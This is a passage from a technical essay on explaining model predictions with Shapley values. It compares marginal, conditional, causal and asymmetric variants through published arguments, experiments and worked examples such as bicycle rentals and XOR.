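Q can be the gap between the rates at which the program approves men and women, rather than one person's prediction. If the program reads only weight-lifting ability, redrawing gender leaves the gap unchanged, while redrawing weight-lifting ability closes it. So the method identifies weight-lifting ability as the input that produces the disparity. Chen and colleagues hoped that conditional Shapley values would help to detect substitutes for a forbidden feature. This method offers a way to look for them while still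 giving an unused feature zero.

For Datta and colleagues, whether to keep the correlations among inputs depends on what is being measured. Their method has to break the correlations because it is meant to find out which inputs a program uses. They contrast it with research on information leaks, where researchers measure how much an outsider could learn about a secret from a program's output. Those researchers have to take the correlations into account because an outsider can exploit them.

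Janzing and colleagues also leave open which values should replace an input. To explain why person A received a different decision from person B, they suggest using B's values instead of random ones, which turns the marginal method into the baseline method. Their premises rule out conditional expectations for anyone asking about the program, but don't require a comparison with the population average. Marginal values also depend on the population as well as the program. If a lender's applicants become older on average, the share of an old applicant's score attributed to age will change, even if the program stays the same.

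### How SHAP came to use the marginal expectation

SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley attributions, computed marginal values years before anyone defended them as the right ones for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee arrived at them by assuming that the features are independent. They simplified further by also assuming that the model is linear, which let them run the model just once with every absent feature set to its average. They presented both assumptions as optional ways to make the computation easier.

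Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, cited several precedents for assuming that inputs are independent, including quantitative input influence. But Datta and colleagues, who developed that method, did not make this assumption. Their hiring example depends on a correlation between inputs, which they deliberately broke to see which input the program responds to. The theory of SHAP treats this intervention as a convenient but inaccurate approximation.

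Aas and colleagues improved the approximation of the conditional expectation in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), and Lundberg himself had tried to do the same for models built from decision trees. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper largely to stop such efforts, because they believed a better approximation makes the attributions worse.

The argument had some effect on the software. Janzing and colleagues thank Lundberg for his comments and report in a footnote that SHAP's method for trees "has meanwhile been changed accordingly". Heskes and colleagues also say the argument contributed to the later "interventional" version of that method. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while a rival package, shapr, estimates conditional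 ones. The meaning of "SHAP values" has also shifted. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses them as its example of the interventional variant, although the 2017 paper defined them by the conditional expectation.

Other researchers still treat the marginal expectation as a shortcut. *shapr* (2025), which documents the rival package, includes the independence approach only for reference and advises against it because it often leads to "incorrect conditional Shapley value explanations". *Causal SHAP* (2025) replaces SHAP's marginal expectation with one that follows an estimated causal graph, and describes this as a better approximation that avoids impossible data points.

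The *shapr* warning is accurate, since marginal values are poor estimates of conditional ones when features are correlated, but it isn't an objection to wanting marginal values. Calling marginal values an "approximation" or "incorrect" assumes that conditional values are the target, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence. They use linear models,

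f(x) = α0 + α1·x1 + … + αn·xn,

because they regard the correct attribution for such a model as known. The prediction minus the average prediction is the sum of the terms αj·(xj − E[Xj]), "and hence", they write, the attribution of feature j is the term with its name on it. They calculate marginal Shapley values with the shap package and conditional ones with shapr, and count the distance of each from αj·(xj − E[Xj]) as its error.

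In the simulations, the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and randomly generated correlations. The model ignores one of three features in one experiment and three of ten in another. The coefficients of the other features are random, as is the input to explain. The three-feature experiment consists of 1,000 runs with 1,000 sampled data points each, and the ten-feature experiment has almost the same set-up. The marginal values are closer to the yardstick and are most precise for the features the model ignores.

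The other experiment uses 10,299 samples of smartphone measurements from people walking, sitting or doing other everyday things. The 561 features are correlated, partly because the person's activity affects all of them. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues pick four features at random, train a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explain its prediction for a randomly chosen sample. The model doesn't have to predict well, since its coefficients are known either way. Again the marginal values are closer to αj·(xj − E[Xj]).

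The results could hardly have been different, because the yardstick is the general formula for the marginal Shapley values of a linear model. Adding feature j to any set of fixed features changes the marginal value function by exactly the amount this formula gives, whatever the correlations are. The only possible source of error is the software's estimate of E[Xj] from a limited sample. With 1,000 data points, that estimate is typically off by about 3% of the feature's standard deviation. An ignored feature has a coefficient of zero, which removes even this error and explains the very precise results.

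Conditional values, on the other hand, miss the yardstick by definition. Take two features with mean zero, where the expected value of X2 given x1 is a·x1 and the expected value of X1 given x2 is b·x2. The two-player formula gives the first feature a conditional Shapley value of

φ1 = α1·x1 + ½·(α2·a·x1 − α1·b·x2).

The experiments measure error against the first term, so they count the rest as error. The rest is credit that shifts between the features because each carries information about the other. In the bicycle example it is ½·(2·0.5·4 − 0) = 2, which is the season's whole share. More data would not reduce it. In the smartphone experiment, shapr also has to estimate the conditional distributions, with its smoothing parameter left at the default, so the measured errors include both this shifted credit and estimation error.

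The standard for measuring error therefore assumes the conclusion. Someone who took exact conditional Shapley values as the truth could run the same simulations and find that the marginal method had the large errors. Both Lundberg and Lee and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* derive αj·(xj − E[Xj]) for linear models, but they start from the conditional definition and get there only by assuming independent features, whereas the dispute is about correlated ones.

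The yardstick has some intuitive appeal, since many people who had never heard of Shapley values would read a linear model term by term. Marginal values agree with this reading, which counts in their favour. But the agreement follows from algebra, so the 2,000 or more runs add no evidence for it. An experiment could be informative if it measured something that neither definition settles in advance, such as how far applicants can improve their scores by acting on the attributions. Chen and colleagues later tried this with a loan model.

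### Setting an input without changing the feature

Since the experiments don't help, the argument depends on its premises, especially the separation of inputs from features. This separation is hard to deny for software, because a program accepts whatever numbers someone types in. Sarpong and Commey note that causal reasoning with marginal values implicitly assumes that one can intervene on the features independently. This is often false of the real features, since nobody can turn summer into winter and keep the weather warm, but it is true of the fields in a record. Janzing and colleagues intervene on those fields instead of the real features, which makes the assumption safe.

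What counts as an input is less clear. Suppose a health program asks for height and weight, calculates the body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and returns it as a risk score. Compare a person of 80 kg and 2 metres, with an index of 20, to a reference person of 80 kg and 1.6 metres, with an index of 31.25. If the program's inputs are height and weight, height gets the entire difference of −11.25. If we instead start the program after the index is calculated, with the index as a third input, the index gets the entire difference and height gets zero. Both attributions are correct and the full calculation is the same, so even if we agree to explain the program, we still have to decide where it begins.

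A related difficulty arises when two inputs record the same fact. The income data that Datta and colleagues use records each person's education twice, as a category and as a number. A program can receive "doctorate" in the first field and the code for primary school in the second, and its response shows how the program behaves. A programmer may learn from this which field the code reads, but it will not help a person who wants to know whether education affected the decision. Redrawing both fields together, as Datta and colleagues do with sets of inputs, gives that person a better answer.

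Heskes and colleagues make a more basic objection. They agree that one should explain a prediction by intervening, but they reject the distinction between features in the world and the model's inputs, and so arrive at causal Shapley values instead of marginal ones. They argue that marginal values can represent only direct effects, the changes a feature makes to the prediction through its own input to the model. A root cause that works through other features, such as a genetic marker, then gets no credit, and they believe people don't normally assign causal responsibility this way.

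Suppose a model receives both a gene and the level of a protein that the gene raises, but computes disease risk from the protein alone. The gene's marginal attribution is zero. Janzing and colleagues can reply that this is correct, since changing the gene input leaves the output the same. The gene raised the protein level in the patient's body before the program received any numbers, so explaining why the level was high, though worthwhile, doesn't involve the program.

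Heskes and colleagues do not dispute the check, and they allow that explaining the algorithm causally leads to marginal values. They disagree about which question to ask, because they want the explanation to include how the inputs came to have their values. A programmer looking for an error in the code needs an explanation of the algorithm alone, but a doctor who asks why a patient has a high score may well need the wider explanation, and could easily take the gene's zero to describe the gene rather than the model.

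## Impossible inputs and correlated features

The main objection to marginal Shapley values is that they depend on being able to enter any number in any field of a record, even if the resulting record is impossible. Suppose a model receives age and employment status, and we want to explain its prediction for a retired woman of 71. When only her employment status is known, the marginal method keeps "retired" and takes the age from another row of the data. If that row belongs to a nine-year-old, the model must make a prediction for a retired nine-year-old. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born as examples of such impossible data.

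These combinations are called off-manifold inputs because they fall outside the data manifold, the region where real cases lie. Strong correlations make that region narrow. No training case resembles a retired nine-year-old, so training does not correct the model's output for one, and tests on real data will not show whether that output is sensible.

The two binary features that always agree show how much can depend on such outputs. Suppose a model returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), the only inputs that occur. Let a be its output for (1, 0) and b its output for (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the marginal method sets v({1}) = ½(1 + a) and v({2}) = ½(1 + b), and the two-player formula gives

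φ1 = ¼ + ¼(a − b) and φ2 = ¼ − ¼(a − b).

Consider a model with two features that are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Its outputs for the impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a and b, which the data do not constrain. When both features are 1, the prediction is ½ above the average. If a is 1 and b is 0, the model returns its first input, which gets the whole ½. If a is 10 and b is still 0, the attributions are 2.75 and −2.25, although the model's predictions for real cases are the same. Off-manifold behaviour can therefore make marginal attributions misleading about how a model treats real cases.

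An analyst can read a linear model's off-manifold behaviour from its coefficients, but a flexible model's behaviour there is harder to predict. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines related importance measures, which shuffle a feature's values among the cases, and identifies extrapolation by flexible models as a significant source of error. The size and direction of the error depend on the learning method, how the features depend on each other and the shape of the function.

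### The case for conditional values

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland start from the idea that v(S) should represent the model's prediction when we know only the features in S. If we measure error by its square, the best guess at that prediction is its conditional expectation given those features. For example, if we know that a woman is retired, we would guess that she is old, but the marginal method does not use this inference.

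They tested several estimators of the conditional expectation on simulated data with three or ten features. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all of their estimators were more accurate than the marginal method once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a model made of step functions, the marginal method's average error was 1.18 and their best estimator's was 0.20. But they computed the "true" Shapley values from the conditional expectation, the reverse of what Janzing and colleagues did in their simulations. The results therefore show which method estimates conditional values best, but not whether conditional values are the right target.

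Aas and colleagues' mortgage example shows how much the choice can matter in practice. The model predicts default from 28 summaries of a customer's bank accounts over a year, which they sort into twelve groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raises the predicted risk most under the conditional estimates lowers it most under the marginal ones. No true attribution is available for comparison, and they trust the conditional estimates because of their simulations.

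Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a model's formula is a poor guide to its behaviour on real cases. Suppose x2 is exactly twice x1 in every record. The models x1 and 5·x2 − 9·x1 then make identical predictions for every record. For a case with x1 one unit above its mean, marginal Shapley values are (1, 0) for the first model and (−9, 10) for the second. Conditional values are (½, ½) for both, because they depend only on the models' predictions on the data.

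Frye and colleagues also describe marginal values as a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem. To explain how a network classifies a handwritten digit, the marginal method keeps some of the digit's pixels and fills in the rest from other digits. The resulting images don't look like digits, and neural networks are known to behave unreliably on inputs unlike their training data.

Frye and colleagues' best evidence comes from outlier detection. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the two kinds perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values failed in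 a quarter of the explanations when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was the most noise. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

An idealised detector that returns 1 for any mixture of 0s and 1s, and 0 otherwise, helps to explain this result. Suppose the input is an outlier with five 1s followed by fifteen 0s. Under the conditional version, the case is probably ordinary if all the known features agree, so v stays near 0 until both a 1 and a 0 are known, and then jumps to 1. In three-quarters of the orders a 0 comes first, so one of the five 1s produces the jump. Each of the five features set to 1 therefore gets 0.15, and each of the other fifteen gets about 0.017.

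The marginal version inserts the known features into ordinary rows, half of which contain only 0s and half only 1s. Inserting a single known feature of either kind therefore produces a mixture of 0s and 1s half of the time. Each of the first five features gets 0.1, and each of the fifteen ordinary features gets 0.033. The inserted values create outliers, which moves credit to the ordinary features, but the first five still rank highest. The errors in the experiment therefore probably come from the real forest, which scores some mixtures as more unusual than others.

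This supports the claim that a model's response to artificial inputs can distort an explanation. However, an explanation counts as correct here if it identifies why the case is unusual in the data. If the forest responds more strongly to the seventh feature than to the second, a marginal attribution that ranks the seventh higher may describe the forest accurately.

### The reply, and some compromises

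Defenders of marginal values can make the same reply in general, that the output for an impossible input is still the model's output. That output can matter. The models x1 and 5·x2 − 9·x1 agree only when x2 is exactly twice x1. If a faulty sensor adds 1 to x2, the first model's prediction stays the same and the second's rises by 5. An engineer would want to know this before relying on the second model, but conditional values would not reveal it.

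The reply is convincing for combinations that might one day occur, such as a hot winter day, but weaker for impossible ones, such as a retired nine-year-old. Marginal values also combine the model's responses to real and impossible inputs in a single number, so someone who sees the attribution of 2.75 cannot tell that it comes from an input outside the data. An engineer who wants to know how a model behaves on such inputs would learn more by testing it on them directly.

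People may nevertheless find the marginal approach easier to understand, which is an advantage, though a clear explanation can still be wrong. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant of Shapley values clearer than the others. This variant draws each absent feature separately, so it produces impossible combinations even more often than the ordinary marginal method.

Several researchers have looked for a middle way. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but restrict it to a region Z where real cases are common:

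v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ].

If the do-operator acts on the program's inputs, this means filling in the absent features as the marginal method does, discarding every combination outside Z, and averaging over the rest. This restricted version differs from conditioning in how it weights the remaining combinations. For a day known to be in summer, conditioning weights each temperature by how often it occurs in summer, while the restricted version weights it by how often it occurs over the whole year, leaving out only temperatures too cold for summer.

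In one simulation, Taufiq and colleagues explained 500 predictions of a model that returns the first of two features and ignores the second. The features have a correlation of 0.85. Marginal values always gave the first feature more credit. Restricted values gave the unused feature more credit in 4% of cases, and conditional values did so in more than 30%. They then changed the model only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. After this change, marginal values gave the second feature more credit in over half the cases, compared with about 10% for restricted values.

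Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region excludes more unfamiliar inputs but moves the results further from marginal values and gives more credit to unused features. When two features always agree, restricting the method to inputs that occur leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The restricted values are then identical to the conditional ones, and the unused feature gets half the credit. The compromise works best when the features are correlated loosely enough that many combinations still occur.

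*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that outputs for rare inputs count for little. But the attributions explain this product, not the model. In an example from Taufiq and colleagues, the model is f = exp(x1²/2) and the features x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed. Multiplying by the density cancels the x1 term and leaves a function of x2, so x1 gets an attribution of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

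### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional values avoid impossible inputs only if the analyst knows how the absent features are distributed given the known ones. Analysts almost never know this distribution and have to estimate it from the data. With ten features, there are 1,022 ways for some to be known and the others absent, and each needs its own conditional distribution.

Using only rows that exactly match the input's values for the features being considered gives all features equal credit whenever every value in the input is unique. Including similar rows helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi tried limits of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and found no clear way to choose between them.

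Aas and colleagues use a gradual version of the same idea. They give each row in the data the weight

w = exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where D is the distance between the row and the input, measured on the known features only. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small σ relies on a few close rows, so the estimates are noisy. A large σ includes rows that have little in common with the input, which biases the estimates.

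In the bicycle example, the choice of σ decides how much credit the season receives. Suppose the day being explained is in the data and no other day has exactly the same season value. The season's share is half of v({season}), since the temperature alone gives the full prediction of 6. With a tiny σ, only the day being explained counts, so v({season}) is 6 and the season gets 3. With an enormous σ, all days count equally, so v({season}) is 0 and the season gets nothing, as under the marginal method. The correct conditional share is 2, but an analyst working with real data would not know that.

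Aas and colleagues tried one of the statistical criteria for choosing σ. It did better than a fixed σ of 0.1 in some of their simulations and worse in others. They also found that weighting nearby rows works well when only a few features are known. Close matches become rare as more are added, so for larger sets they assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution. Their most promising method weights nearby rows when up to three features are known and uses the normal distribution when more are known.

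Current software offers a longer list of options. The *shapr* package, described in 2025, has two main ways of estimating conditional expectations:

- Simulation: generate likely values for the absent features, run the model on the completed inputs and average its outputs. The package can generate these values from similar rows, a normal distribution, decision trees or a neural network. If all features are categories, it can count how often each combination occurs.
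- Regression: train a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates the conditional expectation, and the original model never has to run on an artificial input.

The package has no default among these approaches, so users must choose one. To help them, it reports the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S), a criterion that Frye and colleagues proposed. A lower score means a better estimate of v. But the lowest possible score is usually unknown, so users can rank the approaches but can't tell from the score whether even the best one is accurate. The criterion also measures errors in v, which may cancel or add up when the Shapley formula combines them.

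Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible score for one data set, which records whether people had used each of ten drugs. With only ten yes-or-no features, they could find the conditional distributions by counting, which gave a score of 0.0436. Regression scored 0.0441, simulation with a neural network 0.0536, and the marginal method 0.0634. Regression also had the best score of the three methods on the three larger data sets, though it has to be refitted for every new model. The marginal method's poor scores are expected because the criterion rewards good estimates of the conditional expectation.

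The uncertainty of the final attributions is harder to assess. *shapr* reports standard deviations for its Shapley values, but these cover only the error from using a sample of feature sets instead of all of them. They exclude errors in the estimated distribution, so the reported error may be small even when that distribution is wrong. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that the package provides no confidence intervals of established reliability for its conditional importances.

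Marginal values require none of this modelling, which partly explains why most packages compute them. One version of the popular TreeSHAP method is meant to account for correlations by following the paths in a model's decision trees, but in the simulation with ten skewed features, its average error was 1.18, the same as the marginal method's.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee used three examples in 2020 to argue that each method is useful for a different purpose and that neither is right in general. In their terms, marginal values are "true to the model" because they reflect how a particular model behaves, and conditional values are "true to the data" because they reflect correlations in the data. They were responding partly to critics who saw the existence of two incompatible methods as a fundamental flaw in Shapley attributions.

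The first example is the model that predicts death within five years without using body mass index. It performs reasonably well. Given one person who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 77% of the time. Conditional values give body mass index some credit and marginal values give it none. Both results follow from the definitions, so the example shows how the methods differ but does not favour either.

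The second example is about loan applicants who want to reduce their predicted risk of default. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

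The result of this test was also fixed in advance, although the test looks more practical than a comparison of formulas. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting feature j to its mean lowers them by exactly αj·(xj − E[Xj]), which is the feature's marginal Shapley value. Changing the features in order of this value, starting with the largest, must therefore make the log odds fall as fast as possible.

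The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the others stay the same. But closing several accounts may also change other things the lender records, and nobody can set their age to the average. A fairer test would only include changes that applicants could make, and would account for their effects on other features. As it stands, the example shows that marginal values correctly describe how this model responds to its inputs, and that conditional values can lead an applicant to change a feature that makes no difference.

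Conditional values work better in the third example. Biologists often want to know which genes affect how a cancer responds to a drug, and care little about which model they use to find out. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding random noise. They then trained a Lasso regression to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At each position in the ranking, the conditional method had found more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal method. Both did better than a random ordering.

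This test is the most informative of the three because its correct answer is a list of genes that the researchers chose, not a set of Shapley values, so neither definition guarantees this outcome. Still, the choice of model helps the conditional method. When several genes are strongly correlated, a Lasso regression tends to keep one and set the coefficients of the others to zero. If it drops the causal gene, that gene has a marginal Shapley value of zero for every patient, but the conditional method can still give it credit.

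Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal values for the Elastic Net found about as many causal genes as conditional values for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the main computation for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. So the advantage in the first comparison came from sharing credit among correlated genes, which either the attribution method or the model can do. A biologist can choose a model that does this, but someone who has to explain a lender's existing model can't.

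Even a successful ranking doesn't show which genes are causes. Suppose gene A affects the response, gene B is almost a copy of A, and the Lasso keeps only B. Marginal values give B all the credit, while conditional values give each gene about half. Conditional values would be the same if B were the cause and A the copy. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related Shapley measure of importance as distributing shared predictive information among correlated or redundant variables. This can produce a good shortlist for the laboratory, since it includes both genes, but only an experiment can show which one is the cause.

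The simulation was also easier than real biology. All 40 genes affected the response directly, and no hidden factor influenced both the genes and the response. In real patients, a subtype of the disease might change a gene's activity and also make the drug less effective. The gene would then help predict the response without affecting it, and would still receive credit under conditional values.

Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors. Marginal and conditional values agree for such factors, so there would be no need to choose between the two methods. The attribution would go to those factors instead of the original features. In the mortality model, for example, a factor for body size might replace waist circumference. Someone would first have to identify the factors and establish what they mean.

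## Attributions that follow causal links between features

Conditional Shapley values use only correlations, so they can't distinguish a cause from its effect. To make that distinction, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. "Causal" here refers to causation among the things the features describe, such as the season's effect on the temperature.

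The method still explains the model's prediction, whereas do-Shapley values, which are closely related, explain the actual outcome. But it fills in the absent features differently, because they now respond to the ones that someone sets. In the bicycle example, setting the season to summer warms the air, so the method fills in the missing temperature from summer days. Setting the temperature doesn't change the season, so the method fills in the missing season from the whole year. Because Heskes and colleagues don't separate the season field in the data from the real season, an intervention on a feature reaches the model through everything the feature affects.

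### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the features in S are already fixed and feature i comes next. Fixing it can change the expected prediction in two ways. The model receives the value xi instead of a random one, and the features that i affects may take different values. Heskes and colleagues separate the two by inserting an intermediate step, in which the model receives xi but the other features behave as if nobody had set it. If "rest" stands for the features that are still absent, then

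direct effect = E[ f(x_S, xi, X_rest) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(x_S, Xi, X_rest) | do(x_S) ],

indirect effect = E[ f(x_S, xi, X_rest) | do(x_S, xi) ] − E[ f(x_S, xi, X_rest) | do(x_S) ].

The direct and indirect effects of a feature add up to its marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Averaging each effect over all orderings of the features splits the feature's Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

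In the bicycle example, the model is f = 2·x2, the input is (4, 3), and the season affects the temperature. If the season joins first, setting it to 4 while still drawing temperatures from the whole year leaves the expected prediction at 0, so its direct effect is 0. Letting the season change the temperature raises the expected temperature to 2 and the expected prediction to 4, so its indirect effect is 4. The temperature then adds the remaining 2 directly. If the temperature joins first, it adds all 6 directly, and the season adds nothing because the temperature is already fixed. Averaged over the two orders, the season gets 2, all indirect, and the temperature gets 4, all direct.

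Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects because fixing feature i does not change the distribution used to draw the absent features. The two terms in the second formula therefore cancel.

The direct part of a causal Shapley value can differ from the marginal value. The temperature's direct part is 4 and its marginal value is 6, because when the season joins first, the method compares the day's temperature with the seasonal average of 2 instead of the yearly average of 0. The direct part therefore still depends on the causal graph, and someone who wants to know only how the temperature field affects the output should use the marginal value.

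### Four graphs behind the same data

Heskes and colleagues test the definitions on four causal graphs that produce exactly the same distribution of X1 and X2. The model is still f = 2·x2, the average of X2 given x1 is still 0.5·x1, and the input is still (4, 3). Only the causal story changes:

- Chain: X1 affects X2. The season affects the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature.
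- Fork: X2 affects X1. Now X2 is the season and X1 the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- Common cause: a hidden factor affects both. A genetic predisposition might lead to both obesity (X1) and sleep apnoea (X2), a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, and the model predicts hours of sleep from the apnoea.
- Cycle: X1 and X2 affect each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do.

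Since the model uses only X2, fixing X2 at 3 gives a prediction of 6 in every graph. Only v({1}), the expected prediction after X1 is set to 4, can vary between graphs. It is 4 if setting X1 changes X2 and 0 if it doesn't.

| Graph | Causal v({1}) | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Fork | 0 | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (0, 6) |
| Common cause | 0 | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (0, 6) |
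| Cycle | 4 | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |

The conditional column is constant because conditional values depend only on the model and the distribution of the features, which the four graphs share. Collecting more records would not show which graph is correct, since all four predict the same records. In the fork, conditional values attribute 2 units of the prediction to the temperature, which can't influence the prediction either inside the program or outside it.

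Heskes and colleagues also show that marginal and conditional values are special cases of causal values. Causal values equal marginal values when hidden common causes account for all the correlations between features, and they equal conditional values when mutual influence among the features does. So an analyst who reads conditional values as a causal explanation in effect assumes that every correlated feature influences the others.

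Knowing that X1 and X2 affect each other is not enough to compute the attributions for the cycle. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, by Bucur, a co-author of the original paper, also lists (2, 4). That result assumes that when someone holds X1 at 4, X2 settles at its average among people who happen to have X1 = 4. This is true of some feedback processes but not of the textbook model, in which each variable equals a fraction of the other plus independent noise. In that model, if the two influences are equally strong and the noise equally large, an observed slope of 0.5 corresponds to an effect of only about 0.27 in each direction. Setting X1 to 4 then raises X2 by about 1.07, and the causal values are roughly (1.1, 4.9).

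In the chain, causal and conditional values agree only because the model ignores X1. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which they differ. X affects M, M affects Y, and a model predicts M as 0.5·X + 0.5·Y. All the averages are 0.5, and the input is X = Y = 1. Observing Y = 1 makes it more likely that X was high too, which raises the expected prediction to 0.889. Setting Y to 1 gives no information about X, so the expected prediction rises only to 0.75. The conditional version therefore attributes about 0.31 to X and 0.19 to Y, while the causal version attributes 0.375 to X and 0.125 to Y because it doesn't credit Y for being evidence about its own cause.

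Causal values still allow impossible inputs. The causal link runs from age to retirement, so when someone's status is set to "retired", their age is drawn at random, and the model may again have to make a prediction for a retired nine-year-old.

### Restricting the orders

There is another way to use causal knowledge. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige keep the conditional value function and change the averaging. The ordinary Shapley value gives all n! orders of joining the same weight. They allow any weights w(π) that are not negative and add up to 1:

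φi = Σ w(π) · [ v(i and everything before i in π) − v(everything before i in π) ],

where the sum runs over all orders π. Whatever the weights, the result satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. It gives up symmetry.

Their argument against symmetry uses two features that determine each other completely. Symmetry requires that the two receive equal credit. But if the first feature is known to cause the second, one might want to give the first all the credit, which no method that satisfies symmetry can do.

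The weights can favour remote or immediate causes. To favour remote causes, the method uses only the orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. In the bicycle chain, the season then joins first, and the attribution is (4, 2). To favour immediate causes, the method uses only the reverse orders, and the attribution is (0, 6). The causal graph is the same in both cases, so someone has to choose whether the explanation should start from the season or from the temperature.

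Restricting the orders does not fully replace the do-operator. When the features share a hidden common cause, neither comes before the other, so both orders count and the values are again the conditional (2, 4). X1 still gets credit, even though setting it would have no effect on X2. Heskes and colleagues point out that one can both restrict the orders and use the causal value function, which gives the correct (0, 6) here and still gives (4, 2) in the chain.

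*Asymmetric Shapley values* reports an experiment with census records in which a neural network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The experiment added age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Averaged over the whole data set, sex had a fairly small share under ordinary conditional values but the largest share of any feature under the restricted order, because it predicts many of the later features. This result helps someone who wants to know how far a person's sex shapes the prediction by any route, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the field for sex.

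The same work uses reversed orders to look for discrimination. In simulated college admissions, the university admits 62% of the men and 38% of the women, but only because more women apply to the competitive department. In a second version, men also benefit from unrecorded referrals. The analyst treats the choice of department as a legitimate influence and adds it before gender. Gender then gets a value of zero in the first version and a clearly non-zero value in the second.

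This is the right result, but marginal values could also have produced it. A network that had learned the first process exactly would not use gender once it had the department and the test score, so the marginal value of gender would also be zero. The asymmetric version would add information if the network ignored gender but used a proxy for it, such as a hobby. Gender would then receive credit for predicting the hobby in the orders where gender comes first.

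A third experiment shows how much the values can depend on the order in which features are added. A network detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When the steps are added in time order, their values fall by a factor of about 100 after the first 25. This correctly shows that later steps add little once the earlier ones are known. But each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, as the paper says, so no part of it is systematically more informative than another. If the recordings had started a fifth of a second later, the new opening steps would have received the credit, although they received almost none with the original start.

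### A link with no strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when someone adds a causal arrow that makes no difference. Their example is the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. The features are independent and each value is equally likely, so the average output is ½. For an input whose output is 1, knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at ½, and knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever feature is added second therefore gets the whole ½, and averaging over both orders gives each feature ¼.

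Now suppose the analyst draws an arrow from X1 to X2 with a strength of zero. The model, the data and the effect of every intervention stay the same, but the asymmetric values change to (0, 1/2) because only the order with X1 first is now permitted. The symmetric causal values stay at (1/4, 1/4).

A real but very weak link has nearly the same consequence as an arrow of zero strength, which one could call a mistake. The problem can therefore arise even when users include only causal knowledge that an expert has verified, as *Asymmetric Shapley values* advises. Heskes and colleagues trained networks on XOR data with links of different strengths. As the strength approaches zero, the symmetric causal values smoothly approach the marginal ones, whereas the asymmetric values stay far from them and jump only when the arrow disappears.

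The credit also goes to the wrong feature. The analyst restricted the orders to favour the root cause, but the root cause received no credit. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The feature that joins first is credited only with what it can predict on its own, so everything the two features predict only in combination is credited to the one that joins last. The paper gives the example of an outcome (2·X1 + 2·X2)², where the features are independent and follow the same normal distribution. When credit is measured by how much each feature reduces the variance of the outcome, the second to join gets three times as much as the first, although the formula treats them identically.

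Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for finding root causes. They recommend additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, and prove a condition under which the values behave as intended for such models. The values (4, 2) look reasonable for the bicycle model because it is additive. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which proposes a measure for explaining outcomes, reports that asymmetric values are also inconsistent in that an intermediate feature changes them when the outcome causes the features, but not when the features cause the outcome.

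### Putting the credit on the arrows

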